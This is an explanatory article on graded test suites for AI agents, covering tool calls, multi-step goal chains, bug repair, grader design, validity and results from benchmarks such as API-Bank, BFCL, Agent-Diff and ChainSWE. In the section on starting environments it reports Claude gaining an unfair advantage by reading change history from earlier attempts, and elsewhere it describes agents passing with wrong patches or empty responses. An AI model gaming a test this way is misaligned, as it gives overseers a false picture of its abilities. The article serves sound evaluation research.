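# Graded capability tests for AI agents: tool use, multi-step goals and self-repair as levels of evidence

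## What is a graded test suite for AI agents?

A graded test suite for AI agents is a collection of tasks sorted into levels, each with its own pass mark. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act in steps towards a goal. In the three-level design, the agent first calls a single tool, such as a calendar or a search engine. It then completes a goal that takes many steps, and finally it fixes a real bug in a program, sometimes in its own code. A suite is a ladder if an agent has to pass the levels in order and each pass counts as stronger evidence of ability than the one before.

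Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can solve complex problems, such as debugging software, by using tools over many rounds of feedback. People use the scores to help decide where to deploy an agent, so it matters what the scores are evidence of.

### Agents, models and harnesses

An agent's language model generates text from its input by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and sampling one. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics processors, points out that the same input can therefore lead to different outputs. So an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

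An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, also known as a scaffold, which comprises the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that feeds results back to the model. A model alone can describe how to send an email, but it needs a harness to send one. Testers also use "harness" for the software that runs a test and collects the scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, calls these the "agent harness" and the "evaluation harness". Here "harness" means the agent harness.

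Researchers disagree about what separates an agent from an ordinary program. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and compare those of two companies. OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent write that systems that call tools, pursue an objective over many steps, or adapt over time may all be called agents, although each kind needs a different test. The three-level design follows nearly the same division, except that its top level requires a system to repair a fault, which is much narrower than adapting over time.

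Any score belongs to the model and the harness together, so a report that a model "passed level two" is incomplete unless it also names the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a published set of tasks with a scoring method) built from real software issues. Changing the harness while keeping the same model changed the score by up to 30 percentage points. Evaluators can either fix the harness or report which one they used. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks in one fixed harness, with the same tools, starting environment and budget for every model on a given task. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lets the harness vary and lists it in a separate column next to the model.

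### What happens in one tool call

A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model asks for it in the right form. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, works through an example with the weather in Paris:

1. The harness sends the model the user's question, along with a description of a function named get_weather that takes a location.
2. The model replies with a structured request in place of prose: the name get_weather, and "Paris" as the location.
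3. The harness reads the request and runs the function.
4. It sends the result, 25 degrees, back to the model together with everything that went before.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or makes another request.

The request in step 2 is the tool call. The model executes nothing, and according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives only the tool's description and result, not its code. A capable model can therefore fail a test because the description is vague or the harness garbles the result.

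For a longer task, the harness repeats the same steps. It runs the tool calls in each of the model's replies and returns the results, until a reply contains no tool calls. The mechanism is the same for two hundred calls as for one, but with more calls the model has more to keep track of, and there are more places where an early mistake can spoil later work.

### The parts of an agent test

An agent test consists of an instruction, a starting environment, a set of tools, a budget and a grader. In a made-up example, the agent is an office assistant, and its instruction is to add a one-hour dentist appointment to the calendar for nine o'clock on 14 March.

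The starting environment is a copy of a calendar with two other appointments in it. Each attempt needs a fresh copy. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history from earlier attempts. The three tools are functions that list, add and delete appointments. A budget may limit steps, time or money, and this one allows five tool calls.

The model requests the "add" function with a date, a time and a length. The harness runs it, the calendar software returns a confirmation, and the model writes that the appointment is in place. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the grader is a short program that opens the calendar and checks that it holds one new entry with the right date, time and length, and that the two old appointments are still there.

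This grader rightly ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The grader also disregards the steps the agent took. An agent that lists the day's appointments before adding the new one has done nothing wrong, but it would fail a test that required a single call to "add". Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Programs make fast, cheap and repeatable graders, but they can wrongly fail an agent that takes an unexpected approach. A second language model can grade free text, such as the tone of an email,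 but somebody has to check its grades against those of people, which are slow and expensive to collect.

### From single answers to whole tasks

Most earlier tests of language models had no environment or tools. The widely used MMLU contains over 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its grader compares the model's choices with an answer key. By 2023 such tests were becoming less able to distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 34.5 per cent for people without specialist training.

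Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) concluded in *GAIA* that harder exam questions were the wrong direction. They wrote 466 questions that are conceptually simple for a person but take several steps to answer, such as finding the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website. Each question has one short answer, which is easy to check even when it takes a long search to find. People answered 92 per cent correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15 per cent correctly. By 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had recorded scores of up to 64.8 per cent on the public part of the set.

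GAIA still grades a single answer but changes what an agent must do to reach it. Other benchmarks also change what is graded. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), agent tests differ from their predecessors mainly in defining success as the completion of a whole task. The result may be edited files, working code or a changed database, which is much harder to check than a multiple-choice answer.

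### The three-level design

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an early test suite with graded levels. Li and colleagues interviewed more than 500 users about what they wanted from a model with tools. The requests differed in how many functions the model has to choose from and how many calls one request takes, which gives four combinations. The two with few functions proved about equally hard, since planning several calls is straightforward when every function is in view, so Li and colleagues merged them and kept three levels. On the lowest level (Call), the model calls functions that it has been given. On the middle level (Retrieve+Call), it must first search a large pool for the right function. On the highest (Plan+Retrieve+Call), it has to plan a series of calls, searching as it goes. Each level adds one requirement to those of the level below.

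GAIA also has three levels, but they are based on how many steps and tools a question takes. A Level 1 question takes at most one tool and no more than five steps, Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit. The people who wrote the questions supplied these counts, and an agent may solve a question differently.

In a graded suite whose top level is repair, each level requires the skills of the levels below it and adds new ones. To reach a goal of many steps, an agent needs to make single tool calls correctly, put them in a workable order, carry results from one to the next and notice when one has failed. To fix a bug, it needs to do all of that and also find the cause without being told. It reads unfamiliar code, forms a guess, changes something and runs the program again. The usual grader for this level is a set of software tests. At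 least one is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the others check that the change has broken nothing else.

Scoring the levels separately can help developers find out why an agent fails. A failed forty-step task gives little clue to the cause by itself, but if the agent passes nine out of ten single-call tasks and fails every chain of calls, developers can start by examining how it chains them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends measuring the components of a composite ability separately and includes "agentic capabilities" among its examples of a composite. Treating the levels as a ladder requires the stronger assumption that each higher ability includes the lower ones, which results do not always support. On API-Bank, GPT-4 scored 70 per cent on the top level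 and 64 per cent on the bottom one.

### An invented suite

The suite described next is hypothetical, and its numbers are made up. It serves as the worked example throughout.

A small company has built the office assistant from the dentist task. The assistant has tools for a calendar, an inbox, a contact list and a folder of files, and it can also edit code and run tests. The company's developers write an in-house test suite around these tools and set the pass marks themselves.

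| Level | Tasks | Pass mark | Example | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool use | 10 tool tasks | 8 | Add the dentist appointment | The contents of the calendar |
| Multi-step goal | 5 goal chains | 3 | Find out from the inbox who accepted an invitation, find an hour when all are free, book it and send everyone an agenda | The calendar, the agenda file and the sent mail |
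| Repair | 1 real bug | 1 | Correct a fault that shifts some appointments by an hour when the clocks change | One fail-to-pass test and all existing tests |

A user of the assistant ran into the bug in the assistant's own calendar tool; nobody planted it for the test. The agent receives the user's complaint and the code, but no hint about which line is at fault.

Suppose the assistant completes nine tool tasks and three goal chains and fixes the bug. The company announces that its agent has passed all three levels and can therefore use tools, pursue long goals and repair software. The scores show that the agent passed, but the company needs another kind of support for its claim about the agent's abilities.

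### Construct, task and outcome validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. They call the thing a test is meant to measure a construct, to distinguish it from the score. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea of checking the link between construct and score to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer word problems, and its score is the share of answers that match the key exactly. On the bottom level of the invented suite, the construct is the ability to use tools, and the score is a count out of ten.

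Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Bean and colleagues give an example where it would be weak. Some benchmarks reuse questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators, where the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles large numbers, so it is poor evidence of general mathematical ability, even if every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly. Of the 445 articles in the review, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

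The other two terms, which come from Zhu and colleagues, apply to individual tasks. A task has task validity if an agent can solve it only by having the ability being tested, and any agent with that ability can solve it. The airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, fails this condition. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is that nothing changes. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38 per cent of the tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A task can also lack validity because it fails agents that have the ability. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. A competent agent could fail by saving the script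 somewhere else.

Outcome validity means that a grader reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. SWE-bench Verified falls short because its software tests do not cover every case. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of its tasks with incorrect patches, and their own audit found flaws in outcome validity in seven of ten popular benchmarks. Graders can also be too strict. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, one grader marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…

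In the dentist task, a grader that only searched the calendar for the word "dentist" would accept an appointment on the wrong day, so the task would lack outcome validity. If the calendar already contained the right entry when the attempt began, an agent that did nothing would pass, so the task would lack task validity. If the developers fix both faults and all ten tool tasks are sound, the assistant's score of nine out of ten is good evidence that it can operate this calendar and this inbox. Whether the score is also evidence of "tool use" more generally, including with tools the assistant has never used, is a question of construct validity, which fixing individual tasks can't answer.

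## What does a test of single tool use measure?

The dentist task takes only one tool call, but the office assistant has to decide whether to use a tool, choose one, fill in its arguments (the values the function needs) and read the result. An agent can be good at one of these steps and poor at another, and many tests check only one or two.

### The parts of a tool call

An agent needs the calendar to book a dentist appointment, but not to say how long a check-up usually takes. Test designers often check whether an agent can tell the difference by offering it only tools that do not fit the request, so that the correct response is to make no call. An agent that never calls anything passes all such tests. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), some models that struggled with even simple calls scored almost perfectly on a group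 of tests for unwarranted calls. Training can produce the same pattern. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one round of extra training lowered a small model's accuracy on ordinary calls by 57 points and raised its score for declining unsuitable tools by 7 points.

Choosing the right tool gets harder as the number of tools grows from a few to hundreds. Even with one tool, a model can try to call something that isn't a tool. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, 100 programming problems and one tool for running tests. On 22 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A setting that restricts the model's output to valid calls removed all 22 errors, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61.

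To fill in the arguments, a model has to turn a person's words into the values and formats that the function requires. Li and colleagues saw a model pass a company's name to a function that takes a stock code.

A tool may return a confirmation, a list or an error message. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 results that tools returned to agents on nine public benchmarks, and about one in seven was an error. A test that ends once the model has written its call cannot show whether the model would notice an error. In the experiments of *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), every function returned the arguments it was given, so the scores measured only how accurately the models wrote arguments.

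### Three ways to grade the same call

Suppose the developers of the invented suite expect this call for the dentist appointment:

`add(title="Dentist", date="14 March", start="09:00", minutes=60)`

A reference grader splits the assistant's call into a function name and arguments and compares them with the expected ones. It doesn't run the call, so it needs little compute and works for thousands of functions. But it rejects correct calls that the developers did not foresee. The assistant might write "9:00", or give an end time instead of a duration, and the calendar might accept either. Developers can list several permitted values for each argument, but only the ones they think of.

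A result grader runs both calls on identical copies of the calendar and compares the results. If "9:00" and "09:00" produce the same confirmation, both pass. The method suits calculations especially well. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example from API-Bank in which the reference call passes (5+6)*3 to a calculator. An agent that sends 3*(5+6) gets the same result, 33. For tools whose results change from day to day, such as search engines, the developers have to freeze the results. Li and colleagues did this by recording them once and storing them in the tool.

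If the assistant deletes another appointment before adding the dentist appointment, neither grader detects the deletion, because the "add" call still matches the reference and returns the right confirmation.

A state grader compares the environment before and after the attempt. It finds one new appointment and one missing, and fails the assistant for the missing one. The table shows how the three graders would grade four attempts if the reference and result graders look only at the "add" call.

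| What the assistant does | Reference grader | Result grader | State grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "9:00" for "09:00" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gives an end time in place of a length | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes another appointment, then adds the dentist | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Adds the dentist on the wrong day | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The invented suite already uses a state grader, but that grader checks only the calendar. If the assistant also emailed everyone in the contact list about the appointment, it would still pass.

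### Agent-Diff

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) extended this kind of check to the whole environment. It uses working copies of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy. The software saves every table in the service's database before and after the attempt, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and changed entries.

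Each task comes with a list of assertions about those differences. In one Box task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and put a tag on the correctly filed one. The assertions are that one particular file has gone and that another has gained the tag. If anything else has changed, the agent scores zero for the task, except that reviewers excluded fields such as timestamps, which change by themselves. As a formula:

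task score = *c* × number of assertions met

Here *c* is 1 if the assertions account for every change and 0 otherwise. An agent that meets eight of ten assertions but deletes one unrelated file gets 0 out of 10. The overall score is the sum of the task scores divided by the total number of assertions, which gives long tasks more weight.

Across 224 tasks and nine models, scores ranged from 38.0 for Llama-4-Scout to 88.1 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Most of these tasks take more than a single call. They need 5.3 requests to a service on average, and the agents wrote short programs to make them. The grading works the same way for one call.

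State comparison cannot grade a call that only looks something up, because the call leaves the state unchanged whether or not the agent reads the result correctly. A suite needs a separate check of the agent's answer for these calls. State comparison can also reward inaction, as in the airline part of τ-bench. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found the same fault in its successor, τ²-bench, where an agent passed without processing the two returns a customer had asked for.

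### API-Bank

The grader in API-Bank, the early suite with three levels, runs the agent's call and the reference call, then checks that both read or change the same data and return the same result. The test set has 73 functions and 314 dialogues, with 214 dialogues at the lowest level and 50 at each of the other two.

On the upper two levels, the model has to find the functions itself with a search tool that takes a few keywords and returns the closest match.

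| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call | Plan+Retrieve+Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 38.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 63.7% | 37.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on each successive level. GPT-4 did worst on the middle one, and 68 per cent of its errors were failed searches for a function. For Alpaca, a small open model, the most common error was to make no call. After Li and colleagues trained a version of it on tool use, the most common error was to name the wrong function. A single accuracy figure does not show these differences, which need different fixes. Because these results are for 2023 models, API-Bank is now more useful for its test design than for its ranking of models.

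### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Developers more often cite the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It began with single-turn requests, where the model answers one message with one or more calls, and a reference grader. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software page, the second version added functions from companies and open-source contributors, and the third added longer dialogues. The current one, version 4, added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to formatting. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) gives the weights in the overall score:

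| Group | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 10% | Answer one message with calls to functions that experts selected |
| Live | 10% | Do the same with functions that users contributed |
| Irrelevance | 10% | Make no call, because no function fits |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Work through a scripted dialogue in a simulated service |
| Agentic | 40% | Search the web and use a memory store (half each) |

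EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 5,106 test items, of which 1,124 are irrelevance tests, where the correct response is to call no tool. An agent that never called a tool would earn the full ten per cent of the overall score assigned to that group.

The simplest calls no longer distinguish good models from one another. The small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* scored 95.5 per cent on simple Python calls before any extra training, and Wang and Sang measured 96 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024. A much stronger model can score only a few points higher. User-contributed functions leave more room for improvement, as the first model scored about 76.5 per cent on them. By 2025, Patil and colleagues had found that the best models did well on single-turn calls but had more trouble with memory and long tasks, which now count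 for most of the score.

The multi-turn scores do vary, but not always because of differences in ability. In half of the 800 dialogues, there is a turn where the user leaves out a required value or a required function is unavailable. Under the task definition, the model should ask for what is missing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the grader skips this turn because the reference contains no call to compare with. A model is therefore not penalized for guessing on that turn, but it may fail the whole dialogue if it asks again later, because the scripted user never answers questions.

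Each of these dialogues is paired with a version in which nothing is missing, so Liu and Han could directly measure how well a model decides whether to act or ask. On 223 pairs, they averaged how often a model acted when it had everything it needed and how often it held back when it did not. A model that always acts or always asks would score 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 80.7 per cent, the best of seven models, but its official score on the dialogues with something missing was 32.7 per cent, the second worst. When Liu and Han added one line telling it not to ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, although its decisions did not measurably improve.

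The grader also rejects some correct work. Experts working with Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 200 BFCL attempts by one model and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Some attempts failed because of punctuation, or because of details of the simulated service that were irrelevant to the request. *Forethought* (2026) also reports cases where the model reached the right state in a different way or took setup steps that the reference omits.

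### Single calls and longer work

A model that cannot make a single call cannot complete a task that needs several. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, on 100 programming problems. From the smallest size to the largest, the number of problems on which the harness could read the model's calls rose from 1 to 88, and the number solved after a failed first attempt rose from 0 to 23. Larger models are better at many things, though, so readable calls may not explain the whole rise in problems solved.

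Among models that can make calls, single-call accuracy is a poor predictor of multi-turn performance. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 96 per cent on simple calls but completed 19 per cent of BFCL's basic multi-turn dialogues. The small model that scored 95.5 per cent on simple calls managed 21.9 per cent on the multi-turn group as a whole. After extra training on cleaned-up examples, it did 9.5 points better on the basic dialogues, though its score on simple calls barely changed, at 95.3 per cent. The multi-turn grader's mistakes probably account for some of the drop from simple calls to multi-turn dialogues, but an error rate like the one Vaghasiya and colleagues found is too small to explain most of it.

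### Many unfamiliar tools

The invented suite gives the assistant a few tools that its own developers wrote. Several newer benchmarks use large collections of tools written by other people, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Toolathlon has 108 tasks with 604 tools, and MCPMark has 127 tasks with about 50 tools.

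*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three by number of tasks, with 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. In each task the agent sees between 6 and 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8 of them. The others are distractors, many similar to the right ones, and the request never names a tool. A language model grades the final answer against a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if the answer covers at least 75 per cent of them. The agent can therefore take any valid route to the answer, but it would also pass if it did some damage on the way.

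Of the 20 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 40.2 per cent. Newer models have come out since. Changing the grading model changed a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Bandi and colleagues also used an automated diagnosis to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. Five of the eleven possible causes correspond to a part of the tool call:

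| Part of the call | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The agent used no tool | 10.5% |
| Choosing | It used the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Arguments | It filled them in wrongly | 6.9% |
| Reading the result | It did not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Reading the result | It misread the response | 7.6% |
| Outside the call | It stopped early, misunderstood the task, combined results wrongly or made another mistake | 55.7% |

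Wrong arguments, the errors a reference grader catches best, were the smallest category of failure here. More than half of the failures occurred outside the single call. The pattern differs between models. OpenAI's o3 Pro, which is strong at mathematics and programming, made no tool call in 40 per cent of its failed tasks.

### What a failure or a pass tells developers

If a capable model fails at single calls, the first thing to suspect is the software around it. Wang and Sang first ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the settings recommended in its model family's documentation, and it scored zero on simple calls that it later got 96 per cent right. The model had been writing calls, but in a form that the harness did not recognise. Wang and Sang had to change both the template that tells the model how to write a call and the program that reads it, as changing only one made no difference. In *Measuring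 the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026), the software that ran the model rejected some requests that included tools, and the test recorded each rejection as the model's decision not to call a tool.

Training can also make a model fail a test without removing the underlying ability. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had almost stopped making valid calls after heavy training on mathematical proofs. They trained it on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, and its score on BFCL's non-live calls rose from 4.6 to 83.8 per cent, although none of the examples involved BFCL's functions. Before attributing a score of zero to the model, developers can read its raw output and check that the harness recognises a call when they force the model to make one.

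A pass may not generalise to unfamiliar tools, because the model may already know the tested interface from training. In 2025, Box introduced a set of functions called Hubs, which most of the models tested in Agent-Diff were too old to have seen in training. Giving the models the documentation raised their scores by 19.0 points on Hub tasks, but by only 3.4 on other Box tasks. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that the models remembered the older functions and had to work out the new ones.

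The office assistant passed nine of the ten tasks, which shows that its model and harness work together when a request is complete and one of its few tools clearly fits. The tasks did not require it to pick from 200 unfamiliar tools or ask for a missing date. If the company switched to a calendar with different function names and date formats, the company would have to rerun the calendar tasks.

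## What does a long chain of steps add to short tasks?

In one of the invented suite's five goal chains, the office assistant has to arrange a meeting: check who accepted, find a free hour, book it and send an agenda. An assistant that can do each step on request may still fail the chain. It has four chances to make an ordinary mistake, and its earlier work may make later steps harder, for instance by leaving a wrong entry in the calendar. The chain fails either way, so a low score on long tasks does not show which happened.

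### What "long" can mean

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities that people may mean when they call a task long. The table gives made-up figures for each one in the meeting chain.

| Quantity | In the meeting chain |
|---|---|
| Fewest actions that would do the job | Six tool calls |
| Stages that a grader can check separately | Four |
| Longest run of stages that depend on one another | Four, because each stage needs the result of the one before |
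| Running time | Two minutes, or ten if the assistant keeps repeating a search |
| History in view | The emails it has read, plus every call and result so far |

A task with many steps can have a shorter chain of dependent steps than a task with few. Renaming a hundred unrelated files takes a hundred steps, but if one rename fails, the other 99 are unaffected. Moving a program to a new database layout may take only four steps: changing the layout, then the code that stores the data, then the interface that other programs use, then those programs. Each step depends on the one before, so a mistake in the layout can spoil everything after it.

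How long an agent runs depends on the agent as well as the task. On the 46 command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model Hy3 averaged 435 rounds per task and passed one task, while Grok 4.5 averaged 197 rounds and passed 13. To measure length independently of the agent, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. By that count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, even if a particular agent uses more. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures length by how long a task takes people, but two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ in how many stages they have and how closely those stages depend on one another.

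The number of stages depends on how the designer divides the task. A designer could count booking the hour and sending the agenda as two stages or as one, and any success rate per stage would change accordingly.

### How ordinary errors add up

Let *q*₁ be the agent's chance of passing the first stage, *q*₂ its chance of passing the second once it has passed the first, and so on. If the agent has to pass every stage, its chance of completing the chain is

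*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If every step has the same chance *p* of success, regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of completing a chain of *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 60 per cent of ten-step chains and 36 per cent of twenty-step chains. Its chance of completing a chain drops below one half at 14 steps. At 99 per cent per step, it drops below one half at 69 steps, so a small gain in single-step accuracy makes much longer chains feasible.

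Peng and colleagues use this product as a baseline because it is the expected success rate if the later steps are no harder than they would be alone. The short form *p*ⁿ depends on five assumptions. The table uses made-up numbers to show how departing from each assumption would change the result for a ten-step chain, where the formula gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Assumption | A case where it fails | Chains completed |
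|---|---|---|
| All steps are equally hard | Nine steps succeed 99 per cent of the time and one succeeds 60 per cent of the time | 55% |
| Failures are independent | Half of the chains contain only steps that always succeed, and the other half only steps that succeed 90 per cent of the time | 67% |
| The agent never recovers | It notices and corrects half of its failed steps | 78% |
| There is only one route | One step has a second method that works equally often | 63% |
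| Position makes no difference | The success rate falls by one point with each step, from 95 to 86 per cent | 37% |

Only the last case involves a step becoming harder because of its place in the chain. Departures from the assumptions can also cancel out, so an agent whose results match *p*ⁿ may not meet them.

Recovering from errors can matter a good deal. In *SWE-CHAIN* (2026), agents upgrade Python packages through a series of releases, each time building on their own earlier code. After an upgrade, an agent gets one chance to fix errors that stop the program or its tests from running. For Claude Opus 4.7, this attempt raised precision, a measure that falls when an agent breaks working features, from 67.4 to 80.6 per cent. Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the possible paths instead of multiplying success rates when an agent can retry a step or choose between routes.

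The office assistant passed nine of its ten tool tasks. If each goal chain had four stages and the assistant passed each stage 90 per cent of the time, it would complete about 66 per cent of the chains (0.9⁴), or 3.3 of the five. It completed three, so there is no sign that chaining made the individual stages harder. The comparison is crude because the tool tasks are not the stages of the chains, and a stage may take more than one call.

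### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a more careful version of this comparison. Testers split a long task into stages and decide in advance how to tell whether the agent has passed each one. They then start the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint, keeping the model and harness the same throughout. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected success on the whole task. After that, they let the agent attempt the task from beginning to end and compute

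horizon residual = ln (expected success ÷ observed success)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A residual near zero means that the separate stages predicted the result well. A positive residual means that the agent did worse on the whole task than predicted, and a negative one that it did better, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes.

In one example, an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each of four independent repairs when they are tested separately, so its expected success on all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If it completes all four only 10 per cent of the time, the residual is ln (0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41, meaning that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A tester who saw only the 10 per cent might blame the task's length for every failure, although ordinary errors on the individual repairs would already produce a failure rate of 59 per cent.

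Testers can also split the residual by stage. For each stage, they compare the success rate from the checkpoint with the rate in the full run, counting only runs that passed all earlier stages. The logarithms of these ratios add up to the total residual. Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs, which would put the largest shortfall at the third. But the cause may lie earlier, because an unnecessary edit during the first repair might do no damage until the third repair touches the same file.

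Testers also can't tell from the residual whether the cause was a damaged file, a distracting transcript, a forgotten goal or a skipped check. To separate these, they have to change one thing and repeat the comparison, for example by clearing the agent's history while leaving its files alone. In an experiment cited by Peng and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues changed only the number of errors in the earlier outputs, keeping the format of the history and the moment of testing fixed. Models did better when the history contained fewer errors, so the content of the history matters as well as its length.

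Without such a change, a pattern is easy to misread. In SWE-Marathon, another benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, agents passed none of the 71 runs in which the harness condensed the history partway through, but 8.9 per cent of the others. Condensing may have removed something the agent needed, or runs already in trouble may have grown long enough to need condensing.

Estimating a residual also takes many runs. Suppose testers run the agent 50 times on each of the four repairs and 50 times on the whole task, and get the success rates in the example. A simple approximation from Peng and colleagues gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the residual, so the shortfall could be less than twofold or nearly tenfold. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the whole task, where the agent succeeded only five times.

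Peng and colleagues checked nine earlier studies against this procedure and found that none had followed all of it. Two did test software agents on the same work both from correct starting points and on top of the agents' own earlier changes.

### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, which is a different benchmark from SWE-CHAIN, assembled 100 chains from 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects. All but three of the chains contain three bugs, in their historical order, with some overlap in the code that the fixes change. Seven models attempted every chain in three ways:

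- **Correct state:** before each bug, the testers install the project's own fixes for all the earlier ones.
- **Own edits:** the agent works through the chain in one copy of the project, but starts a new conversation for each bug.
- **Own edits with memory:** the agent also keeps the conversation from earlier bugs.

The figures are averages over the seven models and three ways of managing the agent's history. Those for the first and third bugs cover only the three-bug chains.

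| Starting point | All bugs fixed | First bug fixed | Third bug fixed | Whole chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state | 58.9% | 55.4% | 64.9% | 20.0% |
| Own edits | 36.5% | 55.8% | 21.9% | 17.0% |
| Own edits with memory | 36.9% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 16.7% |

The fall from 58.9 to 36.5 per cent comes from the state that the agents' own earlier work left behind. Having more chances to fail would not by itself lower the first column, because it is an average over single bugs. The later bugs were not harder in themselves either, since agents that started from a correct state fixed the third bug more often than the first.

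The share of whole chains fixed fell much less, from 20.0 to 17.0 per cent. Agents working on their own edits fixed the third bug in about 22 per cent of chains, including the 17 per cent in which they fixed every bug. They fixed it after an earlier failure in only about 5 per cent of chains, compared with about 45 per cent when the testers had supplied the earlier fixes. Most of the loss was therefore in chains where an earlier fix had already failed. If the two whole-chain figures serve as expected and observed success, the horizon residual is only about 0.16. A suite that counted only completed chains would barely show a problem that cut the per-bug rate by more than a third.

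Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on later bugs in runs where agents kept their full history. In 318 of them, or 48 per cent, the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from a correct state. Where they could trace such a failure to one file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the official fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later edited the right file for another bug, but a test still failed because the supporting changes were missing.

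Keeping the conversation history gives an agent a better record of its past work, but does not supply changes the agent never made. Keeping it helped only GPT-5.5, whose share of bugs fixed rose from 42.2 to 46.8 per cent.

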